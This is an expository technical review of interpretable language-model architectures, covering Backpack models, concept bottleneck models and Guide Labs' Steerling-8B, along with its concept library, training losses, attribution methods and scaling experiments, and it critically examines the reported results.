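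Backpack models perform clearly worse than transformers with the same number of parameters. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds from scratch. At 70 million parameters, the original Backpack design had a perplexity of 24.60, compared with 21.09 for the transformer. At 350 million, on a different body of text, the perplexities were 20.48 and 18.02. The differences in loss are about 0.15 and 0.13 nats.

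Most of the gap at 70 million parameters comes from having fewer layers. The sense vectors take up parameters that the ordinary transformer uses for six more layers, and a transformer without those six layers had a perplexity of 23.38. The linear sum accounts for much less of the gap. When Skianis and colleagues added a nonlinear step after it, the original design's perplexity only improved to 23.97, and the contributions of the senses no longer added up to the logits. They suggest replacing the separate vectors for each word with one large shared dictionary, which is close to what PRISM does with its prototypes.

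The researchers changed the design to allow negative weights, whereas the original goes no lower than zero. In a financial sentence, for example, the river sense of "bank" gets a weight of −0.50, which cancels part of its effect. This change closed 31% of the gap at 70 million parameters and 21% at 350 million. Removing the negative weights from a trained model did slightly less damage after words with many meanings than after words with only one, which is evidence against the natural explanation that negative weights exist to suppress wrong meanings. So even when every contribution is exactly known, a natural explanation of what the contributions are for can be wrong.

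Hewitt and colleagues were unable to train larger Backpacks, and Skianis and colleagues leave open whether their improvement would survive at a billion parameters.

### Predicting through named concepts

In a Backpack, people work out what the vectors mean after training. In a concept bottleneck, they choose the meanings first. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for image classifiers. One network, g, maps a knee x-ray to ten values that radiologists use, such as the presence of bone spurs or the narrowing of the joint. Another, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten values alone:

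prediction = f(g(x))

A radiologist who disagrees with the bone-spur value can correct it and see how the predicted grade changes. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale of 0 to 3.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On x-rays, the best version had an error of 0.418 before any correction, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, the best version misidentified 19.9% of birds and the ordinary network 17.5%. These are favourable cases, however. Radiologists assess the arthritis grade from the same features that served as concepts, so the concepts leave out little that matters for the answer.

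### Leakage

Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the two networks. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In joint training, both networks learn together to minimise the error on the final answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. Joint training did better before any corrections, with 19.9% error on birds compared with 24.0% for independent training.

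Joint training also makes leakage possible. Suppose older patients tend to have worse arthritis, and age is visible in the x-ray but is not one of the ten concepts. Anything that improves the final answer reduces the training loss, so g may output a bone-spur value of 0.84 for an old patient with spurs and 0.81 for a young one, and f may learn to use the difference. A test of concept accuracy would count both values as correct, because both mean "spurs present". But the variable now also carries information about age, which a radiologist unknowingly erases by setting it to 1.

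One x-ray experiment is consistent with this. In a joint model with a small λ of 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment between the learned and real concepts, and do not use the word "leakage". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two datasets, warns that its results depend heavily on λ.

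Independent training blocks this route because the small differences between predicted values are absent from the data used to train f. It was also the most accurate method on x-rays once all ten concepts had been corrected, but its error is higher when nobody corrects anything.

### Why a short list cannot cover open-ended text

If a language model's predictions depended only on its concept values, any two passages with the same values would get the same next-token probabilities. Suppose the concepts are four news topics. "The striker scored a" and "The striker scored a goal in the" are both entirely about sport, so "goal" would be equally probable after both. Adding concepts for football or scoring would not help. The concepts would need to cover grammar, names, numbers and whatever else distinguishes one position from the next.

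Somebody also has to choose the concepts and label the training text with them. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) point out that the useful concepts in text depend on the task and context and often combine, which makes them hard to list in advance. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, object that the choice usually falls to domain experts or another language model, which is itself opaque. Their algorithm picks 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories instead. When they forced the 384-number hidden state of a small text encoder through these 100 concepts and briefly retrained the layers after them, its accuracy at sorting news into four topics went from 91.6% to 91.8%.

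We can infer little about text generation from that result, because sorting news into four topics needs only a small part of what is in the hidden state. Ranjbar and colleagues ran a test closer to generation, in which a Qwen model had to supply a missing verb from its whole vocabulary. The version without concepts ranked the candidates better.

Designers of generative models have therefore kept a residual channel beside the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already considered such a channel and saw that if it also carries a concept from the bottleneck, nobody can cleanly edit that concept there. They suggested that an adversarial loss might keep the concept out of the residual channel.

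### Concept Bottleneck LLMs

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) puts this into practice with Llama3-8B, an existing 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model's final hidden state feeds into two parallel layers. One has a neuron for each concept, and the other is unsupervised, so its neurons have no assigned meaning. A final linear layer computes the logits from both. The concepts are the labels of the training datasets: positive and negative for two sets of reviews, four topics for AG News, and 14 categories for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries.

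If the unsupervised layer also encodes that a passage is about sport, the model can ignore its sport neuron. To prevent this, training adds a small linear classifier that predicts the topic from the unsupervised layer. Training adjusts the classifier to predict correctly, while adjusting the unsupervised layer so that the classifier gives every topic the same probability, 25% each on AG News. To the extent that this succeeds, information about the topic can reach the output only through the concept neurons. The classifier is not needed after training.

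For the steering test, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens from the model without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured the text's perplexity under the original Llama3-8B.

| Measure | Version | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
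| Number of concepts | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Detection accuracy | Concept bottleneck | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| | Black box | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| Steering success | Concept bottleneck | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| | Without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Perplexity of generated text | Concept bottleneck | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| | Without adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
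| | Black box | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The concept neurons detect their concepts about as well as a copy of Llama3-8B fine-tuned for that purpose. Adversarial training greatly improves steering. Sun and colleagues describe the version without it as close to random. That is accurate for film reviews, where guessing gives 0.50, but the DBpedia score of 0.21 is about three times the chance level. The black box has no steering score in the table because it has no concept neurons to set. A user could still prompt it for sports news, and prompting of this kind did best in AxBench.

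The researchers call the concept version's perplexity similar to the black box's, but on Yelp reviews it is twice as high, a difference of about 0.68 nats per token. They repeated the experiment with Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, and across the three base models the concept version had the higher perplexity in ten of twelve comparisons. They argue that small differences don't matter because broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500. That may be true of fluency, but they measured perplexity on text the model wrote itself rather than on held-out text, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a loss gap or a compute multiplier.

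Adversarial training keeps labelled concepts out of the unsupervised layer, but it does nothing to keep unlabelled information out of the concept neurons. That information can leak in because the token-prediction loss trains the concept neurons jointly with the rest of the model.

### Protein models from 24 million to 3 billion parameters

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of concept bottlenecks at scale. Its models fill in missing amino acids in a protein, much as other models fill in missing words. They have 718 concepts. Most are database annotations, such as the organism a protein comes from, and 14 are properties that a program can calculate from the sequence, such as electric charge.

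Ismail and colleagues tried to block both routes. They trained the concept layer independently to prevent leakage, and they penalised the cosine similarity between the residual vector and the concept vector to keep concepts out of the residual channel. The penalty is a weak safeguard because a copy of a concept stored in other coordinates is perpendicular to the original but carries the same information. They acknowledge that the penalty encourages separation but does not guarantee it.

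The table below shows how perplexity on 10,000 antibodies changed with model size. Only the model in the bottom row receives true concept values as part of its input.

| Model | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER, ordinary | 8.20 | 2.97 | not tested | not tested |
| ESM2, ordinary | not tested | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Conditional model | 4.57 | 2.62 | not tested | not tested |

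The table gives only limited support to the researchers' conclusion that the concepts cause no significant loss of quality. The bottleneck model did far better than LBSTER, a model from an overlapping team, at 24 million parameters and slightly worse at 150 million. At the two larger sizes, the table compares it only with ESM2, which another group trained. ESM2 kept improving between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, while the bottleneck model did not. An ordinary model trained on the same data at each size would be needed to tell whether the concepts caused this difference.

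Ismail and colleagues found that control did not improve with model size either, even where perplexity fell. To change a property, they masked the 5% of a protein that most affected it, set the concept to a new value and had the model fill in the masked parts. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time, and by about three times as much as in the conditional models.

They checked readability by inspecting the weights from concepts to amino acids, and illustrated this with the smallest model. The weights for electric charge were negative for acidic amino acids and positive for basic ones, matching their actual charges. In a model they had deliberately damaged, the weights for one property were close to zero, a sign that steering that property would fail, as it did. Such checks are easier for proteins than for English, because the vocabulary has only 33 tokens and a program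 can verify some of the concepts.

Even here, the model relies heavily on the residual channel. It computes one set of concept values for the whole protein, so without that channel it would make the same prediction at every masked position. Ismail and colleagues consider the channel unavoidable because no fixed list of concepts can capture everything needed for generation. Steerling-8B, a later model, also has a residual channel, along with a larger library of concepts and further measures against leakage.

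## How Steerling-8B routes predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, trained Steerling-8B from scratch with a concept bottleneck. The model has 8 billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts, compared with at most 14 concepts in the Llama-based models of the previous section and 718 in the protein models. The developers trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, then changed several settings and trained it on another 150 billion in a stage called mid-training.

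### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs call a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions. A variable might have the label "hot drinks", and an attribution, which breaks down the output by cause, might assign it 3.6 points of the logit for "cup".

| Condition | What it requires | What should secure it in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model uses the variable to compute its output | The concept module, placed just before the output |
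| Agreement | Switching the variable off lowers the logit by 3.6, within a set tolerance | A linear final step |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the edit | The mask token |
| Interpretation | "Hot drinks" accurately describes what the variable encodes | Labelled training text |
| Coverage | The variables together account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Training losses that shrink the remainder |

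The first three conditions make up causal faithfulness, which means the number is right. The other two make up semantic faithfulness, which means the label is right and the labelled part matters. Leakage breaks only the fourth condition. The definition doesn't set the tolerance or the share, so whether a model meets it depends on the values chosen for them.

### Atlas: from documents to a library of concepts

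Each concept in Steerling-8B pairs a variable in the model with a card for the reader, which holds a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. The cards had to exist before training, but Guide Labs found no suitable library. Dictionaries of single words miss topics that take several sentences to express, and hand-made sets, such as a list of four news topics, are too narrow. The company therefore built its own library with a pipeline called Atlas.

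The team collected 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics, code and question-and-answer exchanges, and cut them into 44 million chunks. Each chunk contains whole sentences and is about 150 tokens long in ordinary text and 256 in mathematics and code. An open 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The team accepted the redundancy because later steps can merge duplicates but cannot recover a concept that was never tagged.

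To merge the tags, the team used an embedding model to turn each one into a vector, so that tags with similar meanings lay close together, and a clustering algorithm to sort the vectors into 80,000 groups. The Mistral model scored how well the tags in each group belonged together. The team discarded 17,443 groups with low scores, and Mistral wrote a label and description for each of the other 62,557. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left roughly 33,600 topics. Adding short lists of tones, demographic references and safety-related categories brought the library to 33,732 concepts. Science accounts for 38% of them, which reflects the content of the documents rather than an editorial decision.

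*Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) gives an example from a Mesopotamian myth in which Enkimdu and the god Dumuzi compete to marry the goddess Inanna. The tag "mesopotamian-mythology" maps to the concept "Ancient Mesopotamian studies", and "character-conflicts" maps to "Interpersonal disputes". But "goddess-suitors" maps to "Divine Feminine Figures", which omits the suitors. Merging millions of tags into a manageable list loses this kind of detail.

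To label the full training corpus, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. The annotator then labelled about 11 billion chunks. Its training examples marked only which concepts were present, so the lack of a label could mean either that the concept was absent or that the tagging had missed it.

A judge model rated how clearly each tag or concept was present in its chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks 2.94. The team counts a 2 as a success, although it means that the connection is weak or tangential. A typical label in Steerling-8B's training data therefore names something only moderately present. The same Mistral model also wrote the tags, scored the groups, named the concepts and judged the results, so its systematic errors could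 go unnoticed at every stage. People who rated samples of 50 chunks each gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, which suggests that the judge was not too lenient, but the samples were small.

*The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a public dataset of 10 billion tokens that a later version of the pipeline labelled with a separate library of 16,790 concepts.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

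A language model can write a fluent label for almost any group of words, so Guide Labs tested the labels on people. The researchers sampled 100 concepts from across the library's subject areas. For each one they listed the words that were unusually common in its chunks, ranked by lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "kettle" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about hot drinks and 0.001% of the words overall, its lift is 200.

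Nine annotators saw only these word lists. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a single recognisable concept. Of 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2. Agreement between annotators was moderate.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas labels averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Labels taken from a different concept with a similar vector averaged 2.72, and those taken from a neighbour in the subject classification averaged 2.08. The low scores for these wrong labels show that the raters did not approve every plausible name. Atlas labels scored about half a point higher than human names when the word list was clear and 0.22 higher when it was not, as expected if the labels describe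 real patterns in the text.

The comparison with human names is less impressive than it looks because the Mistral model wrote its labels from 50 to 100 tags per group, while the people had only the word list. The first phase may be more informative, because annotators found the words borderline or unrecognisable in 44% of responses. The whole study examined only text and labels and could have been run before Steerling-8B existed, so it cannot show that the model's "hot drinks" variable responds to hot drinks.

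### Filling in masked tokens

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, so it does not generate text strictly from left to right. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a special mask token, so that "She poured the tea into a cup" might become "She ___ the tea into a ___", and the model learns to restore the missing words. The loss is the average error over the masked positions.

In the standard version of this method, every position can attend to every other, including later ones. Each newly filled token therefore changes the hidden states throughout the text, and the model has to recompute them all. Steerling-8B instead divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens. Each position can attend to its whole block and to earlier blocks, but not to later ones. Because a finished block never changes, the model can store that block's attention results and reuse them, as ordinary transformers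 do with earlier tokens.

To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 mask tokens and predicts all of them. In Guide Labs' benchmark procedure, it fills in only the position where its confidence is highest, predicts the rest again, and repeats until the block is full, then starts the next block.

An earlier method, Block Diffusion, used the same attention pattern but trained on both a masked and a clean copy of every text, which roughly doubled the computation. Guide Labs dropped the clean copy and calls the result causal diffusion. In *Causal Diffusion Language Models*, Ismail and Adebayo (2025) compared the two methods at 246 million parameters and found that causal diffusion reached similar benchmark accuracy on the same number of tokens with about half the compute. They also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, where an ordinary next-token model was more accurate than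 causal diffusion throughout. So if Steerling-8B does worse than an ordinary transformer, the cause may be diffusion rather than the concepts.

Guide Labs accepted this disadvantage for two reasons. First, topics and tones usually extend over several tokens, which a diffusion model can predict together. Second, the mask token can represent a missing input. To measure how much "tea" contributed to a prediction, a researcher can remove it and see how the output changes. In an ordinary transformer, the word is usually replaced with a vector of zeros or a padding token. Neither represented a missing word during training, so the change in output may only reflect how the model handles unusual input. Steerling-8B was trained on inputs with masked words, in which the mask token represents an unknown word, so using it to replace "tea" meets the validity condition for inputs.

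Masking a word, unlike deleting it, keeps its position in the sentence, and "poured" still suggests a liquid. The change in output therefore measures what "tea" adds to the information in the other words. A word can matter a great deal to the meaning and still get a low score because the context makes it easy to guess.

### The concept module

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that computes the logits. It contains two small networks that take in the hidden state h. One gives each known concept, meaning each concept in the Atlas library, an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The other gives an activation uⱼ to each of about 101,000 unknown concepts, for which nobody chose a meaning in advance. Every concept also has a learned vector of the same length as the hidden state, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module adds up these vectors, weighted by their activations, and calculates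 what is left over:

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ, ε = h − k̂ − û

The remainder ε is the residual channel. The output step receives the sum of the three parts, k̂ + û + ε. Since the logit of a token y is the dot product of this sum with the token's stored vector W_y, it splits in the same way:

logit of y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

At first, every concept could contribute to a logit. From mid-training onward, the module uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual.

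The following invented example uses far fewer. The model is filling the gap in "She poured the tea into a ___". The two leading candidates are "cup" and "mug", with logits of 9 and 8, as in the first section.

| Part | Activation | Dot product with "cup" | Contribution to "cup" | Dot product with "mug" | Contribution to "mug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: hot drinks | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
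| Known: kitchenware | 0.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Unknown concept 41,207 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.8 | | 0.7 |
| Logit | | | 9.0 | | 8.0 |

Setting "hot drinks" to zero at this step, with everything else unchanged, lowers the logit for "cup" by exactly 3.6, to 5.4, so the agreement condition holds without error. But the same edit also lowers the logit for "mug" by 3.6, so the 1-point gap between the two words does not change. Known concepts supply 6.2 of the 9 points for "cup" but only 0.1 of the gap, most of which (0.8) comes from the unknown concept. A ranking of the largest contributions can therefore explain why the model predicts some kind of drinking vessel without explaining why it predicts "cup" over "mug".

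The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. When nobody edits anything, the three parts add up to the original hidden state h, and the output step receives the same vector it would have received without the module. Subtracting any two vectors from h, even random ones, and then adding them back would give an equally exact split, so the split is informative only if the residual is small and the labels are right.

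An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual path around the concepts, so only k̂ + û reached the output. When the team tried this again with models of about a billion parameters, capability fell enough that they kept the residual. The finished model depends on it less than this result suggests. Removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, according to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026).

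Each active concept changes the logits by a known amount, so the named concepts have a causal effect on Steerling-8B's decisions. An apparently anonymous objection in a forum thread about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, is that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the named concepts having any such effect. This is wrong if taken literally, but a weaker version holds. The named concepts could track the topic correctly while other parts of the hidden state determine the words, as the invented example shows.

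### How training gives the parts their roles

The equations alone do not make one vector stand for hot drinks, or prevent the model from relying entirely on the residual for its predictions. Guide Labs therefore adds three losses to the usual loss for predicting masked tokens.

The concept loss teaches the known concepts to match the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and does not mark which tokens express the concept. The loss therefore combines a concept's activations at all the masked positions t in the chunk into the probability that it appears at least once:

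p = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three positions, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The loss is −ln 0.78, or about 0.24, if the chunk has the label, and −ln 0.22, or about 1.5, if it does not. The formula treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent, even though the annotator may have missed it. It also does little to tie a concept to particular words, because a hundred positions with an activation of 0.015 each also give a p of about 0.78.

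The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture what the labels leave out. It subtracts the vectors of the chunk's labelled concepts from the hidden state and penalises the squared distance between the result and û. The more the unknown concepts capture, the less remains for the residual. Training also randomly zeroes parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% from mid-training on, so that the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

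The independence loss discourages the model from storing the same information in both the known and unknown concepts. It penalises the squared covariance between each coordinate of k̂ and each coordinate of û, computed over a batch of masked positions. If û shifts in a consistent direction whenever "hot drinks" is active, the loss goes up. This is a stronger safeguard than the angle penalty in the protein models, because covariance detects a linear copy wherever it is stored, although it can miss a nonlinear one. In mid-training, the team added a second term applying the same penalty to the residual.

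These losses do not prevent leakage into the known concepts. To limit it, Guide Labs borrowed from the independent training of early concept bottlenecks. During part of training, it replaced the predicted activations with the annotator's labels before the output step, with a probability that fell from 100% to 50% by the end of pretraining. This also kept poor predictions early in training from affecting the output step. For the unknown concepts, which have no labels, Guide Labs similarly substituted the target of the reconstruction loss.

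Labels apply to whole chunks, so the substituted vector is the same at every position in a chunk, and the unknown concepts and the residual must supply any differences between positions. During mid-training, the probability of substitution fell to zero to match actual use, where no labels are supplied. This also gradually removed the barrier to leakage.

### Tracing an output back

Guide Labs offers three kinds of attribution for a passage the model wrote: to words in the prompt, to concepts and to training data. They differ greatly in what they establish.

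Input attribution estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to a logit. In principle, one could replace the word with the mask token and subtract the new logit from the old one. Steerling-8B's developers instead use integrated gradients, which moves the word's vector from that of the mask token to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effect of each step on the logit. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, not on vectors in between, such as one halfway between the mask token and "tea", although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one that the model was trained on. This causes little error if only one word moves and the steps are small, because the total is then close to the difference between the logits at the two ends.

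Concept attribution is the exact split described above. The developers add up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a chunk of output, then rank the concepts by their totals. They use chunks because the labels also apply to whole chunks.

As in the Backpack, the split is exact only at the last step, and it does not explain how the model arrived at an activation of 0.9 for "hot drinks". The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and nearly all the rest belong to a transformer as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to particular questions about an output. Integrated gradients can help slightly. Ismail and colleagues apply the method to a concept's activation instead of a logit, which can show that "tea" raised "hot drinks" and that "hot drinks" in turn raised "cup", but not what the layers did between "tea" and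 "hot drinks".

The last kind, training data attribution, is a similarity search. The system averages the hidden states of a chunk of output into one vector and looks for training chunks with similar vectors. It does not estimate what the model would have written without those chunks. That would require retraining the model or approximating the effect, which the team considers intractable at this scale. A search for the tea sentence might return a passage about afternoon tea that made no difference to the model, because the model learned the same thing from thousands of others. It might also miss a less similar sentence, about pouring paint into a pot, that helped the model learn the pattern.

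The similarity scores depend partly on how two networks other than Steerling-8B represent text. Madsen and colleagues define similarity using the model's own representations, and they note that this makes the scores meaningful by construction. In the actual system, however, the annotator's encoder produced the stored vectors for the 11 billion training chunks, and a small network trained for the purpose translates Steerling-8B's vectors into that format. In a test of the compressed index, 96.8% of searches for a stored chunk returned that chunk among the first ten results. This shows that the index works, but it doesn't measure whether a retrieved passage influenced the output.

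### What an unknown concept explains

The unknown concepts meet the first two of the five conditions as well as the known ones do, because the model computes with them and their contributions to a logit are exact. But they have no labels before training, so whether they meet the interpretation condition depends on what people can learn about them after training.

Guide Labs names an unknown concept by listing the tokens whose logits its vector raises most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives some clear examples, including concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, typographical errors and broken text encoding. These are useful finds because an Atlas-style list of topics would probably have missed most of them. Most unknown concepts score around 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's vectors, while most known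 ones score around 0.35 to 0.45. But a language model that looked at the top tokens and labels rated both groups about equally crisp.

This procedure is post-hoc interpretation, much like naming the features of an SAE. Unlike with an SAE, the model itself uses the vectors, so no second network can introduce reconstruction errors, but the naming problem is the same. Guide Labs compares its token lists with lists from random neurons in three other models, and the neurons' lists look incoherent. A comparison with lists from random mixtures of Steerling-8B's own unknown vectors would be a harder test, because training has shaped those vectors to affect the output.

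The unknown concepts are also less separate than their number suggests. The hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so the module's roughly 135,000 concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular, although Madsen and colleagues argue that it avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. The crowding is much worse for the unknown concepts, because the developers build all 101,000 of their vectors from only 256 shared directions. This saves memory by making the table of vectors about 15 times smaller, but it confines the unknown concepts to a 256-dimensional subspace of the hidden state, where many of them must overlap heavily. The residual holds whatever lies outside both that subspace and the known concepts.

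The most quoted measure of the model's transparency is Guide Labs' figure that the concept module supplies more than 84% of the contribution to the logits on held-out text. This figure combines known and unknown concepts, so a high share doesn't show that named concepts decided a prediction. In the invented example, the share for "cup" would be 91%, even though an unnamed concept did most to decide between "cup" and "mug". Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes all three parts as interpretable, including the residual, but the technical report calls the residual "an uninterpreted channel".

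A user who asked why the model wrote "cup" instead of "mug" would learn that unknown concept 41,207 added 0.8 more to the score for "cup" than to the score for "mug". If the user switched the concept off, the two scores would be almost equal. To learn what the concept means, the user would have to study its top tokens and the passages where it is active, as with a feature of any ordinary model.

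## Steerling's scaling experiments

Guide Labs trained many smaller models with and without the concept module to isolate its effect on performance, because Steerling-8B's loss also depends on the diffusion training, the data and the model's size. From these experiments, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount, and that models with it become easier to understand as they get larger.

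### Four families at four budgets

The experiments cover four families of models. The first two are ordinary next-token transformers and ordinary models trained by causal diffusion, as Steerling-8B was. The other two are versions of these with the concept module between the last layer and the output step. All four train on the same web text with the same optimiser settings. The concept models use the full Atlas library at every size.

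The team set four compute budgets for each family and trained four to six model sizes at each budget. The sizes run from about 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors or the module. Within a budget, a larger model trains on less text. With 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, for example, an ordinary model with 200 million parameters can train on about 54 billion tokens, and one with 1.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion.

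The ordinary families have budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. The concept families start higher, at 10¹⁹, because in the smallest models the module is larger than the transformer, which makes results at the lowest budget unreliable. They go up to 3.09 × 10²⁰. The highest budget overall is about 50 times the lowest, which is less than two orders of magnitude, although Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three. An ordinary family and its counterpart share only about a tenfold range of budgets. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep.

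Before measuring each model, the team annealed it, lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training. For concept models, the team also used this stage to phase out the substituted labels and limit the number of active concepts, as it did in mid-training for Steerling-8B. The results therefore apply to the models in the form people would use.

### From training runs to scaling curves

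At any one budget, a very small model has too few parameters to learn much from all its text, and a very large one sees too little text. The best size lies somewhere between. To find it, the team plots the losses at that budget against the logarithm of the number of parameters P and fits a parabola:

L = a(log P − log P*)² + L*

Here P* is the best size, L* is the loss at that size, and a sets how sharply the loss rises on either side. Suppose models with 100, 200 and 400 million parameters reach losses of 3.10, 3.00 and 3.06. The parabola through these points is lowest at about 218 million parameters.

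Repeating this for every budget C gives four best sizes and four lowest losses per family. The team then joins them with power laws:

P* = a_P · C^(α_P), and L* = a_L · C^(α_L)

On logarithmic axes these are straight lines, so each exponent is the slope of a line through four points.

A power law has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked. The team therefore also fits a joint formula to all the runs in a family, not just the best ones:

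L(P, D) = L∞ + A_P / P^α + A_D / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and L∞ is the floor. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text.

Fitting the parabola is the weakest step. A parabola has three adjustable numbers, so a poor fit is hard to detect with only four to six model sizes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method gives biased estimates of the best size even on artificial data with no noise. The bias is worse when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one, or when parameters and tokens affect the loss at different rates. Joint fits largely avoid this bias. In the concept families, the module burdens the smaller models on each curve much more than the larger ones, so a symmetrical parabola is a doubtful choice.

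### One library for models of every size

Part of the concept module stays the same size in every model, and the rest grows in proportion to the width of the hidden state. Each transformer layer grows with the square of the width, and larger models also have more layers. The module's share of the parameters therefore falls quickly as models get larger.

| Transformer alone | With concept module | Module's share |
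|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 26% |
| 1.51 billion | 1.72 billion | 12% |
| 5.69 billion | 6.01 billion | 5% |

In Steerling-8B the share is about 4%, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest current models.

The module also adds compute. By the team's formula, the smallest concept model needs about 2.9 times as many operations per token as the transformer alone, so it can train on only about a third as much text with the same compute budget. At 1.5 billion parameters, the module adds only about 10%. This relative overhead will shrink as the transformer grows, provided the library stays the same, but any harm the extra training objectives do to the transformer's predictions may not.

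Madsen and colleagues hope to expand the library to millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two vectors as long as the hidden state, one to detect it and one to represent it. At Steerling-8B's width, a million known concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model, unless the team compressed them as it did the unknown concepts.

### Is the cost small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues stated their claim most strongly in a June 2026 summary, writing that interpretable models track ordinary ones "with the same slope and a small constant gap". The table gives the fitted values with their 90% intervals.

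| Family | Loss exponent α_L | Size exponent α_P | Loss floor L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

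An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.060), or about 0.87. Both concept families have steeper slopes than their ordinary counterparts, and the intervals do not overlap. With every tenfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss falls relative to the ordinary models' by about 2% in the next-token pair and 4% in the diffusion pair, so the team did not find a constant gap.

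If the lines continued, a next-token concept model with a loss 5% above the ordinary model's at some budget would match the ordinary model at about 130 times that budget. At larger budgets, adding the module would lower the loss.

Madsen and colleagues instead think the fixed library steepens the curves, because it hurts performance most in the smallest models and so raises the losses at the lowest budgets. This is plausible, but it also undermines the claim of a fixed penalty, because the library's shrinking effect could hide a penalty that grows slowly with scale. Refitting the curves without the smallest models, or making each model's library proportional to its size, would help separate the two effects.

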